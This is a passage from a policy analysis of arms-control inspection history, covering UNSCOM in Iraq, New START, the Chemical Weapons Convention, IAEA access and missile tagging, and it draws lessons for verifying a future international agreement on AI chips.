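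Defectors and other informants provided a third kind of evidence. By the end of 1998, several UNSCOM sources agreed that a small committee under the president's secretary made the main decisions and controlled a unit that moved and hid items. According to a summary by the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, of a 1998 talk on the resignation of the UNSCOM inspector Scott Ritter, Iraq changed its hiding arrangements every 30 days and was hiding all the parts for three nuclear weapons except the cores of nuclear material. The informants had even described the type of truck. Searches after the 2003 invasion found no such weapons, so the detail in the informants' account did not guarantee that it was true.

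### How Iraq tried to learn the targets in advance

Surprise inspections of undeclared sites were very productive at first. After 1992, according to Tucker, inspectors who raided suspect sites repeatedly found nothing, partly because Iraq was getting better at finding out where they would go. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms, offices and conference rooms, tapped their telephones and listened to their radio communications. Iraq also placed several spies in UNSCOM's Baghdad office.

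After Hussein Kamal defected, he met Ekeus in Jordan and exposed the chairman's interpreter, whom he recognised as one of his own agents. Tucker takes this story from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*.

Iraq also got warnings from the practical arrangements for inspections. Inspectors needed helicopters to reach sites far from Baghdad, and Iraq demanded 15 hours' notice so that its air defences would not fire on them. The inspectors tried to hide their destination by reserving a large block of airspace, but Iraq still learned which part of the country they might visit, and so which of its secret sites might be inspected. When teams travelled by road, they took indirect routes so that their Iraqi escorts would not learn the destination until the last moment.

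UNSCOM was slow to recognise the leaks, which Tucker blames partly on the United Nations' culture of sharing information freely. It eventually took what Tucker calls "modest" steps: it set up secure rooms in Baghdad and New York, limited who could read its reports and gave inspectors radio call signs in place of names.

It is hard to say how many inspections the leaks ruined, because an inspector who finds an empty building cannot easily tell whether someone cleared it the night before or it never held anything. Tucker says some sites looked as if staff had carefully swept them clean, which points to a leak. The later discovery that Iraq no longer had large stocks of banned weapons suggests that at least some of the inspectors' tips were wrong.

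### Standoffs and the 1996 access agreement

Even when Iraq did not know in advance which site inspectors would visit, its guards could delay them at the entrance. On 8 March 1996, guards stopped inspectors from entering an Irrigation Ministry building in Baghdad, where they wanted to search for missile documents. The inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who came or went. They got in after 18 hours and found a burning incinerator. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, admitted that Iraq had probably destroyed any incriminating documents by then. Three days later, the same team waited 11 hours outside a Republican Guard barracks.

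The inspectors had learned from Fallujah to watch the exits. At some sites, UNSCOM kept helicopters over the perimeter and told staff not to leave until the search was over. These measures could stop people from taking evidence out, but not from destroying it inside, for example by burning documents in an incinerator.

In June 1996 Iraq declared five guard bases off limits. It had delayed inspections before, but had not refused them outright. The dispute ended on 22 June, when Ekeus and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, reached an agreement. Iraq promised immediate access to all sites, according to Reuters' *Iraq Agrees to Grant United Nations Arms Experts Immediate Access* (1996). In return, UNSCOM agreed to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns, according to a Washington Institute account. They also agreed on a programme of work that gave priority to the issue of concealment.

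The agreement did not settle which security concerns were legitimate, and Iraq kept obstructing inspections at places it considered sensitive. In June 1997 inspectors again faced delays and reported that material had left sites during inspections. In February 1998 the UN agreed to special procedures for eight presidential sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*. That August, Iraq stopped disarmament inspections. The last inspectors left in December, shortly before the United States and Britain began air strikes, and Iraq refused to let UNSCOM back in.

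An agreement on AI chips would face similar arguments. Operators have legitimate reasons to keep outsiders away from rooms where staff handle secret models or military work. But an operator hiding illicit chips would put them in the rooms that inspectors can't enter or must wait to enter. The agreement would need to specify in advance which rooms qualify for restricted access, how long inspectors can be delayed, and what they may watch during the delay.

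### Iraq's objections and the charge of spying

Iraq said the concealment mechanism did not exist. In June 1998 its foreign minister and two senior officials told members of the Security Council that UNSCOM had searched one sensitive site after another for hidden missiles, munitions and documents and had found nothing (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998, *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*). They said IAEA inspectors, acting on UNSCOM's information, had even searched farms, a church and a monastery against their better judgement. In their view, the searches insulted Iraq, intruded on its security and provoked crises that had little to do with disarmament.

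They also objected that UNSCOM gave no weight to its failure to find anything. This was a fair criticism, because no inspection can ever clear a country if finding nothing is taken as proof of better concealment. UNSCOM replied that Iraq had lied to it for years and that the resolution required Iraq to provide a full account. It also had evidence besides empty buildings. In July 1998, for example, its inspectors found a document at air force headquarters suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it. But UNSCOM did not have comparable evidence for every site it wanted to search.

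Iraq had also accused the inspectors of spying since 1991. Aziz called Kay a CIA agent that year, after Kay's team reported its findings directly to the American State Department by satellite telephone. The UN apologised for the call. Kay told the Los Angeles Times that some earlier team members had been on loan from intelligence agencies, but insisted that they were not spying on Iraq. In a 1997 letter, Iraq's government said that claims of a concealment mechanism were "lies" spread by Americans in UNSCOM (United Nations, 1997). It proposed that other countries send inspectors without any Americans.

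Later reporting supported part of the charge. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported, based on government employees and classified documents, that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UNSCOM's teams for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The Institute for Public Accuracy, an American media group, quotes both this report and Butler's statement two months earlier that UNSCOM's people were "absolutely not" spies. Butler may not have known what the Americans were doing.

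Iraq therefore had a real reason, apart from hiding weapons, to track inspectors and keep them out of security sites, though this does not show that it was telling the truth about its weapons. A government that was cheating and one that feared for its leader's life could both have behaved this way. Operators of AI chips might likewise reasonably suspect inspectors of stealing model weights or trade secrets. Inspectors can conclude less from a refusal when the inspection would reveal more than it needs to.

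The inspectors also depended on countries that Iraq distrusted. Without American satellites, Kay's team would probably not have found the second camp in time. UNSCOM later used an American U-2 spy plane and chose which places the plane photographed. UNSCOM's staff could keep and study the film, which they could not do with satellite images. An inspectorate with its own cameras and analysts would be harder to accuse of working for a rival state, though it would still need outside help to find secret sites.

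### How AI chips differ from calutrons

Chips are much easier to move. In the previous section's example, the operator has to clear 4,030 illicit chips, which fill about 504 servers. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the whole load would weigh about 66 tonnes, less than two of Iraq's magnets, and would fit in a few ordinary lorries. A satellite might record the lorries, but they would look like any other delivery to a data centre. Iraq's containers of laboratory glass are therefore a better guide than its calutrons to how well inspectors could track chips moved by road.

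Taking the servers out of their racks would be the slowest step, and it happens indoors. If inspectors gave 15 hours' notice, as Iraq demanded for helicopter flights, a crew that removed ten servers an hour would clear 1,200 illicit chips. An inspector with a sample of 60 would still have an 82% chance of detection. A crew that removed 40 servers an hour would clear everything before the 15 hours were up. Inspectors would need to watch the server halls and loading bays from the moment they announced the inspection, because once a lorry is on the road it may be too late to learn what is in it.

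A photograph of AI chips being moved would also be weaker evidence of a violation. Iraq was not allowed to have calutrons, so a picture of one on a truck nearly proved that it had broken the rules. An AI chip is legal to own and looks the same whether it has been used for a permitted model or a forbidden one. A picture of servers leaving a building would show a violation only if the rules already barred the operator from moving them.

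Iraq could hide its magnets in the desert, but it could not enrich uranium with them there. An operator who moved its chips to another building with enough power and cooling could have them working again within days. Because chips of the same model are interchangeable, it could also fill the empty slots with others.

UNSCOM never had a reliable list of what Iraq owned at the start, so it often could not tell whether anything was missing. Iraq could say that it had melted down a missile part years before and had kept no records. Chip inspectors would be better off in this one respect if they had a register of individually numbered chips, because an operator would have to explain why a chip on the register was not in its rack.

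Random selection would also leave less for spies to steal. UNSCOM's staff in New York chose targets from intelligence reports and planned each mission in detail before the team travelled, so people knew the name of the site and had it in writing long before the inspectors arrived. A single well-placed informer could spoil many inspections. Chip inspectors would still have to plan which data centre to visit, and that plan could leak in the same way. But if they draw the chip numbers only after the exits are under watch, an interpreter could not pass on the list in advance.

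## How inspectors in Iraq accounted for missing items, and where suspicion misled

Inspectors who miss a truck leaving a site can still check later whether anything is gone. UNSCOM did this by calculating a material balance for each kind of banned weapon. It added up what Iraq had imported or made, subtracted what Iraq had used, destroyed or handed over, and asked Iraq to explain the remainder. Chip inspectors could likewise take the number of chips delivered to an operator and subtract the chips they find in the racks and those they can prove have left or been destroyed.

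The method worked well for Iraq's imported missiles but badly for weapons Iraq made itself. By 2003 some governments were treating gaps in the accounts as signs of hidden weapons, which turned out not to exist.

### The count of 819 Scuds

By 1988, Iraq had imported 819 Scud-Bs, Soviet ballistic missiles with a range of about 300 kilometres, and it rebuilt more than half of them to fly about 650 kilometres. The supplier gave UNSCOM its delivery records, including the serial numbers of engines and other parts, so UNSCOM did not have to rely on Iraq for the starting figure. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (October 1997) accounted for 817 of the missiles. The later UNSCOM report that Türk and van Walsum sent to the Security Council listed the evidence for each group of missiles.

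| What happened to the missiles | Declared | Accounted for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and other losses before 1980 | 8 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran, 1980–88 | 516 | 516 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some firings |
| Tests and experiments, 1985–90 | 69 | 69 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for some firings |
| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | 93 | Iraqi documents; independent sources for nearly all firings |
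| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | 48 | UNSCOM watched |
| Destroyed by Iraq in secret, July and October 1991 | 85 | 83 | Iraqi documents; remains of engines |
| Total | 819 | 817 | |

UNSCOM saw only 48 of these 817 missiles destroyed and identified the engines of another 83, so it had physical evidence for 131, or 16%. The accounting for the other 686 relied mainly on Iraqi documents, some of which were open to doubt. For example, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) questioned Iraq's claim that it had fired 14 missiles as targets in a project to intercept missiles. UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, doubted that Iraq would have used valuable weapons that way.

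According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM's chairman said in March 1993 that inspectors could not account for 200 of Iraq's roughly 800 Scuds, and inspectors spent years looking for a hidden force of 100 to 200. By 1997, they had accounted for all but two. They closed the gap by obtaining better records and digging up more debris. Iraq had used or destroyed all 817 missiles they accounted for, and inspectors found none of them in hiding places.

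### What serial numbers could settle

Iraq had blown up its 85 missiles and buried the pieces in the desert. Inspectors excavated the remains in 1996 and 1997, and laboratories examined them with help from France, Russia and the United States. In some cases they could identify a missile from a numbered engine part. A number that matched the supplier's list tied the fragment to one missile, so Iraq could not count the same wreck twice.

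After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons, recovered papers from Iraq's own attempt to account for the missiles. The papers listed all 819 by serial number and recorded what had happened to each. They also included a set of totals labelled "Declaration", which Iraq had given the UN, and another labelled "Facts", which accounted for only 816.

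A swapped engine explained one of the three missing missiles. Iraqi records said a certain engine had flown in a test in December 1990, but laboratory tests on its remains showed that it had never been fired. The crew had used another missile's engine, and the records had not been updated. The Iraq Survey Group judged that the accounts of the other two missiles were still incomplete. Inspectors had seen a warhead from one of them in the debris in 1992 but could not find it again in 1996. For the other, they had found a nozzle in 1992 with a partly illegible number, and the most likely readings matched no missile ever delivered. The nozzle was also missing by 1996.

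The group also found signs that Iraq had based its official account of the secret destruction on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and others, rather than on matching serial numbers, so some of its errors may have been honest. Repairs could cause similar errors in a data centre's records. Inspectors would need the serial numbers of each chip and the server that holds it, and they would need to photograph and secure damaged parts the first time they saw them.

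### Seven missiles that nobody could trace

Iraq's inventory of the missiles it had destroyed in secret also listed seven it had made itself. Inspectors found thousands of pieces of imported missiles but nothing from these seven. Iraq said the seven were training missiles. According to Butler, it also said it had secretly removed their remains from the debris. UNSCOM could not verify what the missiles were or whether Iraq had destroyed them.

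No foreign supplier could say how many missiles Iraq had made, and Iraq did not produce full manufacturing records. It declared 80 sets of combustion chambers and nozzles, the engine parts that burn the fuel and direct the exhaust, and said it had rejected most of them as poorly made. In one passage, FAS mistakenly counted these 80 sets of parts as 80 complete missiles. This made the force Iraq might be hiding look more than ten times as large as the seven missiles in its inventory.

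Inspectors tried to check the engine components by weight. Iraq said it had blown up and buried nine truckloads of them at Al Alam, the riverbed near Tikrit. When UNSCOM dug there in September 1997, everything it recovered fitted into one 12-ton vehicle and could account for only 10 to 15% of the main engine components. After the team left, Iraq said for the first time that it had dug up most of the parts in 1992 and melted them down. Inspectors looked for the metal, but Butler reported that they could verify only about 50 of an estimated 200 tonnes from several meltings. Iraq then said it had thrown some of the material into rivers and canals. Each explanation could have been true, but each also made the evidence harder to recover.

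### Destruction without witnesses

All these difficulties began with Iraq's decision in 1991 to destroy weapons without inspectors present, although Resolution 687 required international supervision. Iraq declared 48 working missiles for supervised destruction and kept back 85, about two-thirds of its force. It also kept back more than half of its chemical weapons and all its biological ones. In March 1992 it admitted that it had kept some weapons back, but said it had since destroyed them. In 1997 it told the Security Council that the destruction had been "entirely unrecorded", because it had not expected to have to prove the destruction.

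Iraq said it had wanted to get rid of things that would complicate and prolong the inspections, but doing so in secret had the opposite effect. Iraq had diverted some equipment from destruction and hidden it, so inspectors could not assume that anything missing was gone. In 1998 it also admitted planting pieces of ordinary warheads where it claimed to have destroyed "special" ones, built for chemical or biological weapons. Inspectors could expose this swap only because they could tell the two kinds of debris apart.

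A country may lie about equipment it has already destroyed, as Iraq did for years about its mobile missile launchers. Iraq first said that several had been lost in the war with Iran, then that it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991. Butler described aerial photographs that showed no destruction at the claimed site at that time, and Iraq changed the date to October. But in August 1997 inspectors identified the remains of all ten imported combat launchers. Iraq may have lied to hide how long it had kept them, but its deputy prime minister ordered his experts not to answer when UNSCOM asked why Iraq had kept banned missile equipment after April 1991.

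### What the 1995 documents changed

Before Hussein Kamal defected in August 1995, UNSCOM had told the Security Council that Iraq was complying in some areas. The documents and admissions that Iraq provided after his defection showed that many of those conclusions were wrong. UNSCOM had often accepted Iraq's declared totals and checked only whether the rest of the account agreed with them. An account checked this way can balance even if it omits a whole programme.

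Iraq now admitted that it had made missile engines and tested them about 20 times. It also admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents and deployed them. In November 1995 it supplied inventories of the items it had destroyed, which inspectors could compare with the debris. UNSCOM started to insist on documents or physical evidence for claims it had previously accepted. Iraq seemed to have withheld some documents, so the new ones could correct the accounts but not complete them.

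One important suspicion had already proved correct. In April 1995, UNSCOM reported that Iraq could not account for certain materials and equipment, and that there was a high risk it had bought them to make biological weapons. On 1 July, before Kamal left, Iraq admitted running such a programme. Inspectors had found it largely by asking about purchases that did not fit Iraq's story. This showed what Iraq had done with the goods, but not whether it still had weapons.

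### Tags on what Iraq could keep

It is easier to keep a material balance than to reconstruct one later. After Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in late 1993, UNSCOM inspected factories and laboratories to record what was in them before routine checks began. It tagged missiles that Iraq could keep because of their short range, and machines that could make either permitted or banned goods. When inspectors returned, they knew that a tagged machine had been moved if they could not find it, and swapped if an untagged one was in its place. Cameras and resident inspectors watched some sites between visits.

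Fetter and Garwin (1990) explain in *Tags* why tagging saves inspectors so much work. Checking a limit on numbers normally requires a complete count, but if every permitted item carries a tag, a single untagged item is a violation, and an inspector can recognise it without knowing how many items there are elsewhere.

Tags reveal changes only when inspectors return to check them. In 1996 UNSCOM added the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile, to its monitoring because Iraq had tried to turn some into ground-attack missiles. Inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. By then Iraq had taken some SA-2s apart and used their engines in a new missile, the Al Samoud 2. It had also smuggled in more engines. Iraq declared 131 imported engines, but inspectors found 231 at one facility, and Iraq then told them about another 149 at a factory. The missile had already flown as far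 as 183 kilometres in tests, beyond the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq began destroying its Al Samoud 2s under supervision on 1 March 2003.

In this case the balance showed a surplus rather than a shortage. A surplus is stronger evidence because inspectors can see and count the extra items. An AI operator with more chips in its halls than the register lists would likewise have to explain extra items that inspectors could see.

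### The suspicion of 2003

The dispute over Iraq's weapons that year was mainly about things inspectors could not see. On 5 February, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was moving banned items out of sites before inspectors arrived. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, replied on 14 February that his teams had made more than 400 inspections without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of them in advance. Powell had also offered satellite pictures of a munitions depot as evidence of a clean-up. Blix said the pictures had been taken several weeks apart and the movement they showed could just as easily have been routine.

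Blix had not proved that there were no leaks. Iraq had obtained warnings in the 1990s, and its 1991 convoy really had carried banned equipment. On 6 March UNMOVIC addressed reports that banned items had been moved, some of them just before inspections resumed. It wrote that items might well have moved, but that the evidence varied in credibility and was sometimes open to other readings, so it was "not possible" to "reach any conclusions". It proposed movable road checkpoints, random searches of freight trains, and helicopters and drones to follow suspicious vehicles.

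Several governments had also told UNMOVIC that Iraq had factories on trucks for making biological weapons. Their reports were fairly consistent, but UNMOVIC could not question the people who supplied the information, and agreement between reports is weak evidence if they might share a source. Inspectors also followed up reports of underground facilities, using radar that can detect hollows in the ground, and found nothing of special interest.

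The missing missile parts raised similar suspicions. UNMOVIC noted that there was no proof that about 50 warheads and a large quantity of fuel had been destroyed, and that Iraq might have kept them for a secret missile force. Two weeks before the invasion, it set out ways Iraq could settle the matter, such as producing specific reports and diaries that inspectors knew existed.

The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It also found that some of the confusion over warheads arose because Iraq, while destroying them, had lost track of which were imported and which were home-made, so nobody could fully reconcile the two totals. An Iraqi document from 1997 accounted for all 819 imported warheads, and the group judged it to be factual but could not verify it. Unreliable labelling probably explains part of the apparent shortage.

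The inspectors had good reasons to keep asking, because Iraq had lied repeatedly and its unexplained purchases had led them to a real biological programme. But by 2003 the gaps in the accounts were mostly 12 years old, and inspectors could not tell from them whether Iraq had hidden a warhead or blown it up without recording it. Reports of trucks moving did not make it more likely that the missing warheads still existed unless someone could connect the trucks to the warheads.

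### Chips reported lost, scrapped or destroyed

A material balance should be simpler for AI chips than it was for missiles. Iraq had fired most of its Scuds, so inspectors had to accept that most of the stock was gone. Using a chip does not consume it, so an operator should still have every chip it received, except those it has sold, returned to the manufacturer or destroyed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator has received 100,000 chips. Inspectors find 94,000 of them, and the manufacturer confirms that it took back 1,800. The operator says it scrapped 4,000, but has only its own paperwork to prove it, and cannot explain the last 200. At the rate used earlier, 200 chips would need about 20 years to complete the forbidden run. But if the operator had also kept the 4,000 it reported as scrapped, its 4,200 chips could finish the run in about 350 days. Inspectors should therefore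 worry much more about the 4,000 chips accounted for only by the operator's paperwork than about the 200 unexplained ones.

The same calculation sets an upper limit on how many of these chips the operator could be hiding. If the starting figure is right and the inspectors have checked the other entries, that limit is 4,200, whatever informants may claim. UNSCOM could set such a limit for Iraq's imported Scuds but not for its home-made missiles, because it never had a reliable total for the home-made ones.

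Inspectors should check claims of loss even when the missing item is supposedly worthless. Iraq said it had "lost" 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, a chemical weapon, and that the agent would have decayed long ago. Inspectors later recovered about a dozen mustard shells at a former chemical weapons storage site and found that the agent was still 94 to 97% pure. An operator might likewise say its missing chips were old or faulty. Inspectors could test some chips of the same age and batch to see whether that was plausible.

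Scrap can also leave a country in usable form. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported after the invasion that Iraqi authorities were shipping out tons of scrap metal, which according to UNMOVIC included engines from banned SA-2 missiles. A scrap dealer's receipt would show that an operator had handed something over, but not that anyone had destroyed it. A bag of shredded circuit boards would be little better, because the pieces might come from other chips and no longer carry readable numbers. Inspectors would do better to confirm each chip's identity while it was intact and then watch its destruction. MIRI's rule of counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction gives the operator a reason to wait for inspectors before destroying them.

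Iraq argued in August 1998 that UNSCOM should either prove that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled most of the information and had a duty to disclose it. A chip agreement could put the same duty on operators and penalise them for failing to account for chips, for example by deducting missing chips from the number they may own. That penalty would not require anyone to claim that the chips were running in a secret data centre. Inspectors would need further evidence to support that claim, such as unexplained power use, a witness who had seen the machines, or a missing chip found in use elsewhere.

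## Notice periods, movement freezes and tags in arms control

The Security Council imposed inspection terms on Iraq, but countries that negotiate as equals have to agree on how much warning the inspected side gets, when it must stop moving things and what the inspectors may see. Their treaties specify these terms in hours and metres, so they are the closest working models for a notice period and a movement freeze in an AI chip agreement.

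### A New START inspection, hour by hour

New START limited the long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and warheads of the United States and Russia from 2011 to 2026. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The treaty's protocol and *Annex on Inspection Activities* set the timetable for these inspections.

The country sending inspectors announced the visit at least 32 hours before its team landed. It named the arrival airport but not the base it would inspect. Each airport served a group of bases, so the host could narrow down the possibilities, much as Iraq did when inspectors reserved airspace for their helicopters. But to be safe, a host hiding a missile would have had to prepare every base in the group.

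The team leader named the base in writing within four hours of landing. The host then had one hour to impose a movement freeze, called "pre-inspection restrictions", and up to 24 hours to bring the inspectors to the base. Without the freeze, the host could have used those 24 hours to drive a mobile missile away, but the freeze left it only the first hour.

During the freeze, the host could not remove any missile, mobile launcher or bomber from the base, or any closed vehicle, container or covered object large enough to hold an item that inspectors might want to see. It also could not open silo doors that were shut when the freeze began, start taking missiles out of their launchers, or start adding or removing warheads. The only exception was work to deal with an emergency involving one of the weapons. Once the inspectors arrived, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers could not move even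 within the base.

A freeze on AI chips would need both kinds of rule. A ban on removing chips from the building would stop relocation, but a crew could still exchange a used chip for a clean one from a storeroom inside. The operator would therefore also have to keep server racks shut from the moment the freeze began, just as silo doors must stay shut in a missile freeze. The size threshold would be harder to apply to chips. Most traffic at a missile base is too small to hide a missile and could continue, but almost any bag can hold a chip, so guards would have to stop or search everything that left.

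The host also enforced the freeze itself until the inspectors arrived. The other country could use satellites to look for moving launchers, but checking a chip freeze would require watching loading bays, as described earlier.

When a base was made up of several separate areas, the freeze exempted vehicles on the roads between them until they reached one of the areas. The same gap would arise for a company with several data centres on one campus, and drawing the boundary around the whole campus would be simpler.

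### From the chosen missile to the examined one

At an operating base, inspectors chose which missile to examine only after they arrived. By then the host might have known for a day which base they would inspect, but the movement freeze had been in force there for nearly all that time. Once the inspectors chose, the freeze ended for every other launcher but continued for the chosen one until they reached it. Chip inspections would need the same sequence of freeze, selection and release, for the reasons given earlier.

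The host often had to take the chosen missile, or the front section that carries its warheads, to another place for viewing. The host could have swapped it on the way, and much of the annex deals with preventing this. Inspectors could watch the launcher from within 50 metres. Before the front section was loaded into a vehicle, inspectors could check that the vehicle did not already contain another one. They could then follow the vehicle without losing sight of it.

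If the host wanted to prepare the warheads in a closed room, inspectors could search the room first. They then watched or sealed the entrances while the host worked out of their sight, and they checked anything leaving that was large enough to contain a warhead. The warheads the host later showed them therefore had to be the ones it had taken in. Chip inspectors could use almost the same procedure when moving a chip from its rack to an examination room.

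Each missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, a number that the host country applied and could never change, and the two countries exchanged lists of these numbers. The treaty did not limit how many missiles each side kept in storage, but both had to continuously report where those missiles were, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, adds that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory. Inspectors could therefore read the number on a stored missile and check whether it belonged at that base. A missile brought in from elsewhere to fill a gap would have had the wrong number for that base.

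New START's identifiers were not especially hard to copy. Each country chose the technology and size of its own numbers. If a missile was stored in a launch canister, the host put the same number on the canister. The two governments could probably accept this because a copied number was useless without a spare missile to put it on, and spare missiles are expensive and hard to hide. A spare AI chip is far cheaper and fits in a drawer, so a plain serial number protects a chip register less well than it protected New START's lists.

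The United States and Russia conducted more than 300 inspections under New START, according to *New START expires*, an article on the news site buzb.uz. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that neither country is now under a legally binding limit, and that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the main limits informally. The offer was for one year and excluded verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

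### Why chemical inspectors can afford to arrive later

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member country that suspects another of breaking the rules to request a "challenge inspection" of a site there, carried out by inspectors from the convention's own organisation. No government is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, so the deadlines for these inspections have been tested only on paper and in exercises.

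The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires that the host be told which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. No later than 12 hours after the landing, the host must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the site, using traffic logs, photographs or video, but it does not have to freeze movement. With the shortest permitted notice, a full day can therefore pass between the host learning the location and having to record departures. The host may make these records itself until the inspectors reach the site.

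The next delay comes from negotiating the boundary. The country that requests the inspection proposes a perimeter, and the host can propose another that encloses all of the first. The host must bring the inspectors to one of these perimeters within 36 hours of their landing. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after that, the host's perimeter becomes final. The host therefore has up to 108 hours after the landing to let the inspectors in. Including the minimum notice, it may have had five days before they enter.

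Chemical inspectors can tolerate delay better than chip inspectors could. While they wait, they can sample air, soil and waste water from a band around the perimeter, and a plant that made nerve agent may leave traces long after its equipment has been removed. Illicit chips leave no such traces in a room, so an inspector who arrives after five days may find only some cables.

Once at the perimeter, the inspectors take over monitoring the exits. They may identify and film departing vehicles and, with some restrictions, look inside them. But the convention exempts people leaving the site and their personal passenger cars. That exemption makes sense for drums of chemicals and large reaction vessels, but if a chip agreement copied it, a member of staff could drive out with dozens of AI chips in the boot.

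### Two hours' notice, or none

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations, fuel plants and laboratories to weapons. Many countries also have an agreement based on the agency's 1997 Model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places beyond those they routinely measure. The agency calls this "complementary access" and must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already at a site for another reason, they can ask to see any other place there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

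The agency can also make some of its routine inspections unannounced, so that the operator learns of the visit only when the inspectors arrive. In a short-notice random inspection, the operator gets brief notice of a visit on a date it could not have predicted. The fuel-plant trial and "mailbox" declarations described earlier were both designed for visits of this kind.

The table compares the three systems. Times in the last two columns are measured from when the host learns which site is involved, and the chemical entries assume the shortest permitted notice.

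| Inspection | When the host learns the site | First control on what leaves | Inspectors' arrival and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Within 4 hours of the team landing, after at least 32 hours' general warning | Removal ban within 1 hour | At the site within 24 hours |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, undeclared site | At least 12 hours before the team lands | Host records vehicles within 24 hours | At the perimeter within 48 hours, inside within 120 |
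| Chemical Weapons Convention, declared chemical plant | At least 12 hours before the team lands | Host records vehicles within 24 hours | At the perimeter within 36 hours, inside within 39 |
| IAEA complementary access | At least 24 hours ahead | No general freeze | After the 24 hours |
| IAEA complementary access during another visit | Normally at least 2 hours ahead | No general freeze, but inspectors are on site | After the 2 hours |
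| IAEA unannounced inspection | When inspectors arrive | No general freeze, but inspectors are on site | On arrival |

The delay before the first control matters more than the delay before inspectors arrive. At the rate assumed earlier, ten servers an hour, a crew could remove only 80 illicit chips before New START's freeze took effect, but 1,920 before the chemical rules required anyone to record a vehicle. An agreement that gave operators a day to arrange escorts and security passes could still work if its freeze began within an hour or so and someone could check whether the operator obeyed it.

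### Borrowing from the site next door

Short notice at one site may not help if the operator has another site nearby. The IAEA calls it "borrowing" when an operator covers a shortage at one plant with material from a second. The operator returns the material after inspectors have measured the first plant and before they visit the second, so they count it twice and both plants appear to have what they should.

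An operator could borrow chips in the same way. Suppose it should have 10,000 chips at each of two data centres but has sent 1,000 from the first to a secret site. Before inspectors count the first data centre, the operator brings over 1,000 chips from the second. It returns them before the second count, so the inspectors count 20,000 chips, although the two data centres hold only 19,000.

To stop one plant from lending nuclear material to another during inspections, the IAEA visits both at the same time, or so close together that nobody could move the material between visits. This takes more inspectors and works only if the lending plant is among those inspected. An operator with 20 data centres could borrow chips for an inspected site from any of the other 19. It might be cheaper to freeze movement at all 20 and then visit them in turn, as long as inspectors could use cameras or seals to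 verify that no hardware moved. The burden would then fall mainly on the operator, which could not move hardware until the visits were over.

New START had a milder version of the same idea. An inspection team could go straight from one base to another without returning to the airport. The team named the second base before finishing its work at the first, and the host had to take it there within 24 hours. So while the host was preparing for the first inspection, it did not know which base would be next.

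Numbering each chip makes borrowing much harder. The 1,000 borrowed chips would have the second data centre's numbers, and 1,000 of the first data centre's chips would still be missing. An inspector who drew 60 numbers from the first site's list would have a 99.8% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. To avoid detection, the operator would need to clone the missing chips' identifiers onto the borrowed ones, which is the same forgery that any other substitution requires.

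### Why Cold War planners wanted tags

Weapons planners faced a similar counting problem in the 1980s. They could count missile silos by satellite because silos don't move, but mobile missiles travel around the countryside and are often hidden. An inspector who saw ten missiles at one base and ten at another a week later could not be sure that there were 20.

*Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994), a report for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, explains why this became urgent. A 1987 treaty had eliminated entire classes of missile, so any missile of those classes that an inspector saw would be a violation. START, the predecessor of New START, would let each side keep some missiles, so inspectors needed a way to recognise the permitted ones. The tags that Fetter and Garwin recommended would let them do this if nobody could copy or transfer the tags.

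The United States showed one such tag, the "reflective particle tag", to the Soviet delegation in 1989. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, made it from tiny flakes of a shiny iron mineral mixed into clear plastic. A technician applied the mixture directly to the missile, where it hardened with the flakes at random positions and angles. An inspector read the tag by photographing it under light from each of 20 directions, and a computer calculated how closely the pictures matched those taken when the tag was new.

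The tag is hard to copy because each flake catches the light from some directions and not from others, so the pattern of bright spots changes from one picture to the next. A printed photograph of the tag would not glint differently under each lamp, so a forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of the flakes themselves. The reader also had a video microscope so that inspectors could look for signs of tampering.

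Contractors built ten reading systems sturdy enough for use outside a laboratory and tested them in November 1990. Sandia then changed the tag to make it easier to apply, faster to set, more reflective and harder to tamper with. In a second trial in April 1992, the new tag performed better than the original. Hill and colleagues considered the systems suitable for field use with minor modifications, but the agency put them in storage. New START later relied on ordinary identifiers.

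Several rival designs had problems that would also matter for chips. One used ultrasound to read the random structure of the missile's own casing, so nothing had to be attached. It rarely matched readings from two different samples, but it too often failed to match repeat readings of the same sample, particularly when the scanner was slightly out of position. Another tag had a distinctive radio response that changed with temperature, and no comparison method could correct for the change. A third, made of optical fibres, had such unreliable connectors that the testers could not take enough readings to judge it.

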